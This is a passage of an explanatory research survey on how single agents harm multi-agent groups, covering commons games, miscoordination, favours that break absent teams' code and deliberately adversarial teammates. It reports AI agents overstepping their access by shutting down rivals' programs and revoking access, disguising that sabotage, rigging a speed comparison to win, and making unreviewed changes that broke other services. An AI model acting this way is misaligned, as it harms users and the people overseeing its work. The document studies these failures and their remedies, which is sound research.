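One user can ruin a shared resource even if all the others hold back. Suppose GovSim's lake is full at 100 tons, and four of the five fishers take their sustainable 10 tons each while the fifth takes 30. The remaining 30 tons double to 60. If all five try to repeat their catches in the second month, they need 70 tons, so they empty the lake.

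The greedy fisher loses too. If the five divide the last 60 tons in proportion to what each wanted, it ends with about 56 tons and the others with about 19 each. If all five had held back for a year, each would have caught 120 tons. The other four can keep the stock at 100 tons by halving their catch to 5 tons each. The greedy fisher then catches 360 tons in a year and the others 60 each, so it gains from overfishing only if the others cut their own catch.

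### A greedy newcomer in GovSim

Piatti and colleagues tested how well a cooperative group withstands such a member. Four GPT-4o agents first had three months in which to settle on a limit. A fifth agent then joined, with no knowledge of what had happened before. Its instructions were to make money, take risks and break rules if necessary, without caring whether any fish remained. The table compares these groups with ordinary GPT-4o groups, over five runs of each story:

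| Story | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Harvest per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 100% → 100% | 12.0 → 12.0 | 71.4 → 81.0 |
| Pasture | 20% → 0% | 6.6 → 4.4 | 57.9 → 11.5 |
| River | 40% → 0% | 9.2 → 3.4 | 68.8 → 12.0 |
| All three | 53% → 33% | 9.3 → 6.6 | 66.0 → 34.8 |

The newcomer did no lasting damage in the lake, where ordinary GPT-4o groups caught much less than they safely could. In one run, it took a large catch on arrival and then cut back after the others talked to it about their limit. On the pasture and the river, where GPT-4o groups were already struggling, no group with a newcomer lasted the year.

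The fall in harvest is probably overstated. A group that exhausts a resource of 100 units has taken at least 95 of them, or 19 per agent, so the figures of 11.5 and 12.0 cannot cover the whole run. Raising both to 19 would put the overall average at about 40, still far below 66. Piatti and colleagues told the original four agents, but not the ordinary groups, that they cared about their village. If that made the four more cooperative, the test understates the harm.

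Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, put a more determined agent into GovSim. One of four agents followed a month-by-month plan for a particular kind of misconduct. Another model wrote the plan in advance and revised it during the run. Without such an agent, GPT-5-mini groups survived every run and harvested 120 units per agent. With one, they survived 20 percent of runs and harvested 55 units per agent. GPT-4.1-mini groups went from surviving every run to surviving none.

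These averages cover six kinds of misconduct. Agents that openly took as much as possible, or rushed to take resources before the others, caused the fastest collapses. Groups lasted longer with an agent that lied about its intentions. The greedy agent's instructions included depleting the resource as quickly as possible, so ordinary selfishness may do less harm.

Agents in the cooperative groups of four took an average of 10 units each per month, when they could have taken 12.5 without shrinking the stock. Under one of the greedy plans, an agent would take 25 units a month, raising the total catch to 55, only 5 more than a full lake can replace. But if nobody adjusts, the shortfall grows each month, and the stock runs out in the fourth.

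### One permanent defector among four

A simpler game shows who gains and who loses. In their 2026 study of strategies written by language models, Willis and colleagues used a common-pool game in which *n* players share a stock *S* that starts at its capacity, *k*. In each round, a player either cooperates and takes *S*/(2*n*) or defects and takes twice as much, *S*/*n*. The remaining stock, *R*, then grows to

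*R* + 2*R*(1 − *R*/*k*),

up to the limit *k*. If everyone cooperates, half of a full stock remains and it grows back completely.

If a fraction *c* of the players always cooperate and the rest always defect, the remaining stock is *R* = *cS*/2. The stock stops changing when growth brings it back to *S*, which happens at

*S* = *k*(3*c* − 2)/*c*².

With one defector among four players, *c* is 3/4 and the stock falls towards 0.44*k*. If *c* is two thirds or less, the formula gives no positive stock and the resource dwindles to nothing, so two defectors among four are enough to exhaust it.

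Applying the rules for 20 rounds, the length that Willis and colleagues used, gives these totals:

| Permanent defectors | Each defector | Each cooperator | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.50*k* | 10.00*k* |
| 1 | 2.88*k* | 1.44*k* | 7.21*k* |
| 2 | 0.78*k* | 0.39*k* | 2.34*k* |
| 3 | 0.39*k* | 0.19*k* | 1.35*k* |
| 4 | 0.25*k* | – | 1.00*k* |

A lone defector gains 0.38*k* compared with full cooperation, while the three cooperators together lose 3.17*k*, about eight times as much.

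From round 13 on, the stock is below half its capacity, and the defector earns less per round than it would have under full cooperation. But its large early catches keep its running total ahead until round 50, so it gains by defecting in a 20-round game.

A cooperator has no reason to defect too, because that would cut its own total from 1.44*k* to 0.78*k*. If players had to choose one action for the whole game, one defector and three exploited cooperators would be an equilibrium.

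### What makes one defector more or less harmful

In a larger group, one defector takes a smaller share of the stock. With one defector, the formula gives a final stock of zero in a group of three, 0.63*k* in a group of five, 0.92*k* in a group of 16 and 0.98*k* in a group of 64. The final stock in this game depends on the defectors' share of the group, and a third is enough to bring the stock to zero at any group size.

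A single defector does less damage to a larger group, but it also has less reason to stop. With five or more players, the stock stays above half its capacity, so the defector keeps earning more in every round than it would under full cooperation.

The damage also depends on how strongly a depleted stock recovers. Suppose five players share the GovSim lake and follow the harvesting rules from the game of Willis and colleagues, so that four take 10 percent of the current stock each and the fifth takes 20 percent, leaving 40 percent. In that game, a small remaining stock nearly triples, so the resource settles at 0.63*k*. The lake's fish only double, so its stock shrinks by 20 percent every month without levelling off.

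A group can create its own margin by taking less than the resource can replace. If the four restrained fishers in the full lake took 7 tons each instead of 10, the fifth could take 22 tons without shrinking the stock. But some of the possible harvest goes unused whenever nobody defects.

Some shared benefits disappear suddenly when contributions fall below a threshold. Willis and colleagues included two games without a stock that show the difference:

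- **Public goods game:** each player contributes one unit or keeps it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among everyone.
- **Collective-risk game:** each player again contributes or keeps one unit. If at least half of the players contribute, everyone receives 2 units, and otherwise nobody receives anything.

With four players in the public goods game, each additional defector lowers the group's total by one unit, from 8 with no defectors to 4 when everyone defects. In the collective-risk game, the first two defectors raise the total from 8 to 9 and then 10, because two contributions are enough. The third defector cuts it to 3, so the effect of defecting depends on how many others have already defected.

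Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) found in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* that groups of language models can fail in this way over a very small shortfall. Six agents start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool misses its target of 120, a disaster may destroy everyone's savings. In groups running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, each agent almost always paid exactly 2 units per round, and the groups never missed the target. When one Qwen3-235B agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group met the target in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually skipped its last payment.

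If the risk of disaster is 90 percent, skipping that payment cuts the group's expected savings from 120 units to about 12. Qwen's own expected savings fall from 20 to about 2, so skipping it is a mistake even by a selfish standard.

Groups running Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 contributed more than they needed to, so they could make up for the same partner. Haiku agents contributed only about one extra unit each. In all-Grok groups, agents gave away so much that they kept only about 5 of their 40 units on average.

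### When the others absorb, match or punish

When restrained members make up for a defector, they can protect the group's total but end up worse off themselves. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had four agents choose between harvesting apples and cleaning. Cleaning earned nothing, but the apples depended on enough agents doing it. All four agents ran Gemma-3-12B, a small open model. They instructed three agents not to take advantage of others and the fourth to deceive the other three for its own benefit.

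Without messages, the deceiver earned 3.76 per round and each of the others earned 2.14. When the agents could exchange messages, the deceiver earned 7.13 and each of the others earned 1.38. The group's total still rose from 10.18 to 11.27, so an observer who looked only at the total would have concluded that communication helped.

The cooperators could not easily protect themselves. In a two-player game, either player can stop cooperating with a partner who cheats. Here, a cooperator that stopped cleaning would have harmed the other cooperators as well as the deceiver.

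In some groups, the defector instead comes to match the others. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found that in a 20-round public goods game, groups of only Qwen Plus agents never contributed when they could not communicate. But when one Qwen agent joined four Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents and they could talk, the Qwen agent contributed in nearly every round. In mixed groups with both Qwen and Grok 3 and no manager who could fine them, those two models drifted towards giving nothing by the last round.

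Seyedin and colleagues conclude that peers can contain one defector but not two. Their results suggest that the outcome also depends on which models the peers are. Each mixed group had five different models, and one group included Qwen but not Grok. Without a manager, that group's cooperation rate still fell by at least 9 percentage points. The rate is a lenient measure because it counts any contribution above zero as cooperation.

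Punishing a defector by taking more of the resource is risky, because the punisher becomes another defector. Suppose that in Willis and colleagues' game, the three cooperators respond to a first defection by defecting from the second round on. Together with the original defector, they empty the stock immediately. The defector ends with 0.46*k* instead of 2.5*k*, so a selfish player that believed the threat would cooperate, as in Cave's version of the fishery. But if the defector ignores the threat, each cooperator that carries it out ends with 0.34*k*, instead of the 1.44*k* it would have had if it had kept holding back.

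In the GovSim experiments of Kulshreshtha and colleagues, agents instructed to punish did the least damage of the six kinds, because they acted only after others had exceeded a limit. But one of these agents planned to take 40 units every month from then on if anyone took more than 8. Four agents could safely take 12.5 each, so a harmless catch could have triggered a collapse.

Groups of people seem to cope better than groups of older language models when one member over-consumes. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues had groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents harvest apples alongside a bot that constantly over-harvested. A tree disappeared for good if someone took its last apple. The human groups left more apples and trees, probably because they spared the last apples. Exchanging messages helped the GPT-4 agents,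 but they still did worse than the human groups.

The experiment cannot isolate the bot's harm because the groups also suddenly lost apples in every test. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (2024) had varied how long such bots stayed and found that groups coped less well when the bots stayed longer.

### Mixed groups of four to 256

Real groups may contain many selfish members, and those members may adjust to what the others do. Willis and colleagues tested such groups with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote 512 "collective" and 512 "selfish" strategies for each game, first in words and then as a program. Willis and colleagues then formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 from a single model's strategies, drawing 200 groups for every possible mixture of the two attitudes.

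Each group's score measures its total payoff on a scale from 0, the worst possible result, to 1, the best. Full cooperation in the common-pool game scores 0.95. One permanent defector among four lowers the score to 0.65, and two lower it to 0.14.

The models' strategies broke down at different points:

- **Common-pool game:** Gemini did well in groups of four whatever the mixture, but in groups of 64 it scored only about 0.5 even when every strategy was collective. Claude and GPT scored highly at every size when all their strategies were collective. When most were selfish, they did worse as the group grew.
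- **Public goods game:** Gemini kept a good score even when every strategy was selfish. Claude's and GPT's scores dropped sharply once about 60 percent of the strategies were selfish. In groups with a selfish majority, GPT came close to the worst possible result.
- **Collective-risk game:** Claude needed about 40 percent collective strategies to do well, GPT about 45 percent and Gemini about 50 percent. With a selfish majority, results deteriorated faster in larger groups.

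These selfish strategies did less harm than permanent defectors would have, because many of them cooperated under some conditions. In the common-pool game, Claude's selfish strategies took a lot at first but often held back later, when the stock was likely to be low. Gemini's selfish strategies were more likely than the other models' to start by cooperating, which helped its groups in the public goods game.

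The players in these results were fixed programs that small models wrote with little reasoning effort. A more capable agent could revise its strategy during play. The players also could not communicate. They saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, not which ones, so no strategy could single out a greedy member, and any retaliation fell on the whole group.

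## How an agent harms its team without meaning to

A greedy fisher takes too much because it expects to gain. An agent can also badly harm its team without gaining anything, even when every member receives the same reward.

### A partner that experiments

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied pairs of Q-learners with a shared reward. In their "climbing game", agents A and B each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the amount in the table:

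| | A plays a0 | A plays a1 | A plays a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B plays b0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B plays b1 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| B plays b2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best pair of actions is a0 and b0, and the agents have no conflict of interest that could keep them from it. But if just one of them switches to its middle action, both lose 30. The learners typically miss the 11 and settle for 7, in four steps:

1. At first, both act almost at random. Against a random partner, a0 earns A an average of (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3, while a2 earns 3.7. B's averages favour b2 in the same way, so the pair starts out playing a2 and b2 for a reward of 5.
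2. B occasionally tries b1, gets 6 instead of 5, and switches.
3. A finds that a1 earns 7 against b1, and also switches.
4. Any further change by one agent alone would lower the reward, so they stay there.

A pair that had already found the 11 could lose it again. Suppose B normally plays b0 but, with probability *e*, picks one of its three actions at random. A can then expect these rewards:

- from a0: 11(1 − *e*) + *e*(11 − 30 + 0)/3 = 11 − 17.3*e*
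- from a2: *e*(0 + 6 + 5)/3 = 3.7*e*

The two are equal at *e* = 11/21, or about 0.52. Above that rate, A earns more by abandoning the best action, even though B still plays b0 almost two thirds of the time. If A explores instead, the threshold for B to abandon b0 is slightly higher, at 11/19 or about 0.58, because b2 is a worse fallback than a2. Learners often start with exploration rates well above these thresholds and reduce them gradually, so they can learn a low value for the best action before their partner starts to explore less.

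The more agents a team has, the more often at least one of them is exploring. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) point out in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* that if each of *n* agents explores with probability *e*, the probability that at least one is exploring is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With ten agents that each explore 5 percent of the time, at least one is exploring on about 40 percent of steps. An independent learner cannot tell whether a teammate is trying something once or has changed its policy. If it adapts too quickly, its own change disrupts its teammates' learning.

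Claus and Boutilier tried to correct this pessimism in a related game. Two pairs of actions were worth 10 each, a safe pair was worth 2, and mixing the two best pairs brought a penalty. With ordinary exploration, the agents sometimes ended up with 2. They reached 10 every time when they judged each action by the best result it could bring, weighted by how likely the partner was to choose the action needed for that result. Agents that were optimistic without this weighting did badly because they could not agree on which of the two best pairs to play. These experiments were preliminary, and the successful method requires agents to see what their partners did, which independent learners cannot do.

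Researchers still use the climbing game as a test. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) combines it with tasks with a similar structure, such as one in which two agents must push a boulder together and both receive a penalty if only one tries.

### Conventions that clash

The two driving models that blocked emergency vehicles each followed a sensible rule, but the rules did not match. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that they need only know in order to coordinate. If all cars drive on the right, they can avoid collisions without knowing where the others are going. Driving on the left would work equally well, so a newcomer cannot deduce the convention from the task.

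Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, had language models play a small game of this kind. One agent, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, and her partner Bob has to name it. A correct answer earns them both 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. She can also turn a light on or off for free, but they have not agreed on what the light means. If Bob reads the signal correctly with probability *p*, using the light earns 20*p* − 10 on average. The light is the better choice only if *p* is above 75 percent.

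Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, turned the light on for a cat and acknowledged in its written reasoning that the choice was arbitrary. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, thought it natural for the light to mean a dog. Gemini did well when paired with itself because it used the same convention every time, so a test with copies of one model would have missed this mismatch.

Telling the agents that their partner was an identical copy made the results worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5 percent of the time, down from about 75 percent. The rest of the time, it turned on the light no matter which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light.

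In another test, five models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, wrote programs for the game instead of choosing each move. They often used alphabetical order to pick a convention, but they didn't always pick the same one, because some treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but "Hund" comes before "Katze" in German.

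As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues gave all the agents a short written principle: avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. The agents then consistently removed the wall. The principle reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But in games where agents could have built up a convention as they played, it made them too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option. It also requires separate developers to adopt it beforehand.

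Much stronger models have since narrowed the gap between scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents two hours to write a program that plays Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game. The agents were told to make their programs play well with programs that other agents had written independently, but they could test each program only with copies of itself. The table compares the programs' average scores over six kitchens with those of two reinforcement-learning methods. In self-play, an agent trains only with copies of itself. Other-Play is an earlier method that discourages arbitrary conventions.

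| Method | With its own partner | With a partner from a separate run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-Play | 142 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 181 | 159 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

The self-play agents were good cooks, but pairing two of them from separate runs reduced the score to zero. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) found no meaningful difference between pairing agents from separate runs and pairing agents from separately written implementations of a method. This suggests that pairing agents from separate runs of the same method is not too easy a test.

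Greater capability alone did not prevent clashes. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked models to score as high as possible with copies of themselves, more capable models did score higher with copies, but the gap between their scores with copies and with unfamiliar partners also grew. Designers who want agents to work with strangers therefore have to make that the goal.

Writing the conventions down also helps. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give one another hints, a standard reinforcement-learning method scored 24.5 out of 25 with its training partner. It scored 4.0 with a program that follows conventions human players use. A program written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.9 with that same convention-following program, and 20.3 when Fable had a written description of the conventions. The convention-following program scores 21.1 with a copy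 of itself.

Another approach is to train an agent with partners that expose its weaknesses. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, measure an agent's failure with a given teammate by its cooperative regret:

*V*(teammate, best partner) − *V*(teammate, agent),

where *V* is the team's expected total reward. This separates an agent that works badly with a good teammate from one whose teammate would do badly with anyone. Their method repeatedly generates a teammate with which the agent has high regret, then trains the agent to work with it and with earlier ones. The resulting agents had the highest average score with unfamiliar teammates on five of six tasks.

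Generated teammates must still be capable of good teamwork, or the agent learns little from them. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef that cooks well in a narrow kitchen but, if a partner comes too close, stops for safety and stays stopped. After that, no partner can finish a dish. The robot may have learned to stop because its designer valued safety, or because its training rewarded it for making its partner fail. An observer who saw only the blocked kitchen could not tell whether the harm was accidental or deliberate.

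No amount of training can prepare an agent for every partner. Suppose two agents must each pick up one of two objects at the same time, and they succeed only if they choose different ones. One possible partner always takes the first object, and another always takes the second. An agent that doesn't know which partner it has will sometimes fail with at least one of them, whatever it does.

### Favours that harm someone else

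An agent that helps one colleague may harm another who is absent. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) had pairs of agents work on separate tasks in a shared codebase. One agent's task required a change to a file that belonged to the other. A reviewer was supposed to handle such changes and would have rejected any that harmed other teams. When the reviewer was unavailable, the agent that owned the file often made the change as a favour, although it would get no reward for doing so.

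Half of the main test's tasks were "traps", in which the obvious change would break a service belonging to an absent team. In one example, an agent needed a page limit of 1,000 items instead of 100. The owner raised the limit for every service rather than adding a separate setting for the one that needed it. In another, the owner could have safely added a new entry at the end of a numbered list, but inserted it in the middle, which changed the codes of later entries that other services relied on.

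Every trap had a safe alternative, but 43.7 percent of the favours in traps harmed the absent team. The rate depended on the model and on two practice tasks at the start, while the reviewer was still available. These tasks were harmless in some runs, and in others they were traps where the reviewer rejected harmful changes.

| Model | Harmful favours after harmless practice | Harmful favours after practice with traps |
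|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 75% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 50% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 1% |

Claude agents also did favours, in about 29 percent of tasks, but they nearly always found the safe way to do them, so the other models could have avoided most of the harm they caused and still helped. The absent team's loss was an externality, and the agents had little warning of it because the tests they could run still passed after a harmful change and each agent saw only its own results.

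Choudhury and colleagues tried to reduce the harm in runs where GPT-6 Luna faced only traps. In one condition, agents lost points for harming the absent team. In two others, an automatic check reported failures after each task. One version of the report listed the files agents had edited, and the other identified the change that caused the failure.

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Tasks the agent needing help completed |
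|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 77.5% | 43.9% | 77.5% |
| Harm penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 70.5% |
| Simple feedback | 82.5% | 25.5% | 83.0% |
| Detailed feedback | 87.0% | 20.7% | 83.5% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all tasks in which a favour did harm. This share falls from 34 percent without a remedy to 17 percent with the penalty, 21 percent with simple feedback and 18 percent with detailed feedback. The penalty and the detailed feedback prevented about the same amount of harm, but the penalty made agents less willing to help. In one case, an owner made a safe change when there was no penalty, but only expressed support for the change when there was one. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of losing points, because agents in the penalty condition also received repeated messages about the harm.

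Telling agents to change only what their own task required eliminated favours and the harm they caused, but left the colleague's task undone. Using the reviewer worked better. In a comparison where the reviewer was always available, the agents did no favours, and the agent that needed help completed 93 percent of its tasks instead of 54 percent.

### Thresholds that no agent can see

In the favour experiment, a single agent's change broke the service. Harm can also build up from contributions that would each be safe alone. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, calls this accidental steering. Several agents act on a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, and together they push it into a state where the quantity an agent measures no longer reflects that agent's goal.

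Manheim illustrates this with a small model. Each agent *i* controls one variable, *xᵢ*, and judges its progress by that variable alone. What the agents really want depends on the total, *X* = Σ*xᵢ*, and on a threshold, *T*:

- If *X* is at most *T*, every agent's true result is *a* + *X*.
- If *X* is above *T*, every agent's true result is *a* − *X*.

Suppose the constant *a* is 0, the threshold is 100, and five agents have each set their variable to 19. The total is 95, and everyone's result is also 95. One agent then raises its variable to 25. Its own measure improves by 6, but the total becomes 101 and everyone's result falls to −101.

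If the other four agents had been at 10, the same step to 25 would have brought the total to 65 and helped everyone. Whether the step is useful or disastrous depends on variables the agent cannot see. Testing each agent alone would not reveal the danger, because no agent can reach 100 by itself.

Unlike Hardin's herders, these agents want the same thing, so a shared reward would not fix the problem unless they could also see the total or the reward as it changed. Seeing the total helps only if somebody knows where the threshold lies, and Manheim warns that people often discover such limits only when something breaks. In one of Manheim's examples, fleets fish in several regions and each sees only its local stock, while their combined catch brings the whole fish population close to collapse. Fishing fleets are usually also selfish, which increases the danger.

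Manheim's model is an illustration, not an experiment, but simple programs have caused runaway effects in practice. Manheim cites two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. Each program followed a fixed rule that did not account for their combined effect.

### Instructions that cannot all succeed

In the cases so far, all the agents could have succeeded if they had coordinated better. But sometimes agents on the same team have users who want incompatible things. Even when a compromise is possible, an agent may put its own user's task first, as some did in *Worse Together* when they stopped other people's jobs without consent.

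Anthropic tested a more direct conflict in its August 2026 study of emerging multi-agent systems, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. Three copies of the same Claude model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different language. All three worked on the same machine, and none knew about the others at first. Each run lasted four hours, and each model had 120 runs.

An agent in this position sees its work disappear or stop running. Agents from every model Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, although the most likely innocent explanation is that someone else has a different assignment. They began to protect their own work and sabotage their rivals by shutting down the others' programs and taking away their access. Some disguised what they were doing. Each act of interference seemed to confirm the other agents' suspicions,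 so the conflict escalated.

The sabotage was deliberate, but no user had asked for it, and it began with a misunderstanding. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups. A run could end by force, when one agent locked the others out, or through passivity, when all but one gave up. It could also end in a truce that all three accepted, or remain unsettled. The models differed widely:

- With Mythos 5, one of the more capable models, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce.
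- With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours.
- With Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models, most runs settled within two hours.

In many of the runs that ended well, agents recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions. They left written apologies, removed the harmful programs they had installed, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide.

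The 98 percent figure covers only how runs ended, so it leaves out harm along the way. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done before the truce. Anthropic notes that the Mythos models often locked the others out before resolving the conflict, and that more capable models can take forceful action faster. A person who lost access during that time could be harmed even if the agents later resolved the conflict.

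A truce can also leave some users without what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare the speed of their versions and keep the fastest. In one of these runs, the agent working in the programming language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents gave up their users' instructions. The agents had settled among themselves a question that was for their three users to decide.

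## How a deliberately harmful teammate causes large losses

Unlike a greedy fisher, an adversarial teammate may gain nothing from the damage it causes, so a tax or a share of the group's reward gives it no reason to stop. It can do more damage when the other agents rely on it more heavily.

### Power over a teammate

*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) describes a group of agents that can each make a product alone or form an assembly line. The line produces more, but if any one agent stops, everyone's output stops. Training for output alone can therefore make every agent a single point of failure.

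They measure the danger by asking how much agent *i* would lose if teammate *j* turned against it for one step. Let *Vᵢ*(*s*) be the total reward that *i* can expect from state *s* if everyone follows their usual policies. Let *Vᵢ*(*s*, *a*) be the total it can expect if *j* takes action *a* now and then returns to its usual policy. The power of *j* over *i* is

*Vᵢ*(*s*) − min *Vᵢ*(*s*, *a*),

where the minimum is over all of *j*'s possible actions. If every action open to *j* costs *i* the same 10 units, *j* has no power over *i*, because *i* loses the 10 units whatever *j* does.

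Power regularization trains each agent to maximise its task reward minus *λ* times the power that its teammates have over it, added up over all steps. With several teammates, Li and Dennis use their average power. The designer chooses the weight *λ*. A small game shows its effect. An agent can rely on its teammate or defend itself, and the teammate can cooperate or attack:

| Agent's choice | Reward if the teammate cooperates | Reward if it attacks | Teammate's power | Regularized score |
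|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 − 3*λ* |
| Defend | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Without a penalty, the agent relies on its teammate. Once *λ* exceeds one third, it gives up 1 unit of reward for safety.

In this one-step game, *λ* can also stand for the probability that the teammate attacks. The agent can then expect 3(1 − *λ*) from relying on the teammate, which is the same score. Li and Dennis use a more general version of this equivalence to prove that a group of power-regularized agents always has an equilibrium. The standard proof does not cover such groups, because the penalty depends on the agents' policies as well as their actions.

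The penalty has to apply in every state, including states that the team would never reach if everyone behaved. If the agents counted only the power their teammates had at the start, they would have no further reason to limit an agent's power after it had failed, because their calculation allowed for only one failure. They would go back to using the assembly line and include the agent that had just failed.

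### What robustness costs

Li and Dennis tested two training methods in a simulated kitchen. One occasionally replaces a teammate's action with a harmful one, with probability *λ* at each step. The other calculates the teammate's power at every step and subtracts a penalty for that power from the reward. The second method needs a simulator that can go back and try a different action.

Two cooks shared the reward for soups made of either three onions or three tomatoes. One cook could reach only onions, and the other only tomatoes. They shared a pot in the middle, and each had a private pot farther away. Neither could take an ingredient out of a pot, so a single tomato spoiled an onion soup. In the time available, they could make nine soups if one used the middle pot and the other its private pot, or eight if both used their private pots.

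Agents trained only on the task reward earned 104.9. With *λ* set to 0.25, the power penalty lowered this by 10 percent, to 94.4, and reduced the average power of one cook over the other by about 61 percent.

In a second version, the ingredients became chemicals that exploded when mixed, at a cost of 100,000. Li and Dennis set *λ* to 0.0001 and got these averages over five runs:

| Training | Task reward | Power over the first cook | Power over the second cook |
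|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.7 | 140,000 | 242,000 |
| Occasional harmful actions | 105.0 | 297,000 | 78,000 |
| Power penalty | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

The power penalty removed nearly all of the danger, again while reducing the ordinary reward by about 10 percent. Training with occasional harmful actions did not achieve this, because the actions were too rare for the agents to learn much from them. An episode lasted 105 steps, so at a rate of 0.0001 per step, a harmful action occurred in only about one episode in 95.

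This method protects against one bad step at a time, so a teammate that sabotages the work for a whole episode could do more damage than the measure captures. The kitchen also offered a safe alternative that was nearly as good, but on tasks that no agent can do alone, avoiding dependence on teammates could reduce performance by far more than 10 percent.

### The price of malice

Power describes a relation between two agents. *When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) proposed a measure for a whole system, called the price of malice. It compares a group with both selfish and malicious users to a group in which everyone is merely selfish. The price of anarchy instead uses full cooperation as its baseline.

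Their example is a network of computers threatened by a virus. Each owner can pay 1 for protection or risk infection. The virus starts at a random computer and spreads to every unprotected computer it can reach through other unprotected ones. The owner of an infected computer loses *L*. In a network of *n* computers, the owner of an unprotected computer in a connected group of *k* unprotected ones therefore has an expected cost of *Lk*/*n*. The malicious owners claim to have protection but do not.

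Moscibroda and colleagues placed the computers on a grid, but a ring makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose 100 computers form a ring, infection costs 10, and protection costs 1. If every tenth computer has protection, the others form groups of nine, and each unprotected computer has an expected cost of 0.9, so none of them gains by paying for protection. A protected computer that dropped its protection would join two groups together and face an expected cost of 1.9 instead of 1. No computer gains by changing its own choice, so this is an equilibrium.

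Suppose one of the ten owners who claim to have protected their computers is lying. That owner's computer then connects two groups of nine, and the expected cost for each of those 18 computers rises from 0.9 to 1.9. The total cost for the 99 honest owners rises by a fifth, from 90 to 108.

A coordinator would protect about every third computer, for a total cost of about 47. A liar between two unprotected pairs would then add only 1.2 to that total. In this network, better cooperation among the honest members also limits the harm a dishonest one can do, because fewer computers depend on each protected one.

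Fear can have a similar effect. Suppose the owners know that one of them is lying, but not which one, and each prepares for the worst case. Groups of nine are then too risky, and protecting every fifth computer is an equilibrium. Even with the liar present, the honest owners' total falls to 55, from 90 when nobody lied or worried about a liar. Moscibroda and colleagues call this the Fear Factor.

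Taxes or payments can bring selfish users closer to the coordinator's plan, but malicious members do not respond to incentives. Moscibroda and colleagues therefore conclude that often the only solution is to defend the system against malicious members or keep their number small.

### One bad unit in a trained team

Early reinforcement-learning experiments measured how much a single member could cost a team that had learned to depend on all of its members. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used battles from the video game StarCraft II. Five units, each with its own policy and all with one shared reward, fought five opponents. Lin and colleagues took over one unit and played 500 games for each way of choosing its actions:

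| Behaviour of the fifth unit | Average team reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Its trained policy | 20.0 | 99.8% |
| Random actions | 11.1 | 3.4% |
| The action it rated lowest | 10.5 | 1.0% |
| A policy trained to lower the team's reward | 9.4 | 0% |

A unit that took its lowest-rated actions was enough to cause most of the loss. It walked out of sight and stayed there, which left four units to fight five. The unit trained to do harm also hid until its team was almost beaten, then went to the enemy and was killed. It occasionally lured teammates along.

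The unit could cause almost the same loss with its original policy. Lin and colleagues left the policy unchanged and slightly falsified the unit's observations, which cut the team's reward by 10.62, compared with 10.65 when they controlled its actions directly. The teammates would have seen the same behaviour in both cases, but excluding the unit would not have dealt with whoever was falsifying its observations.

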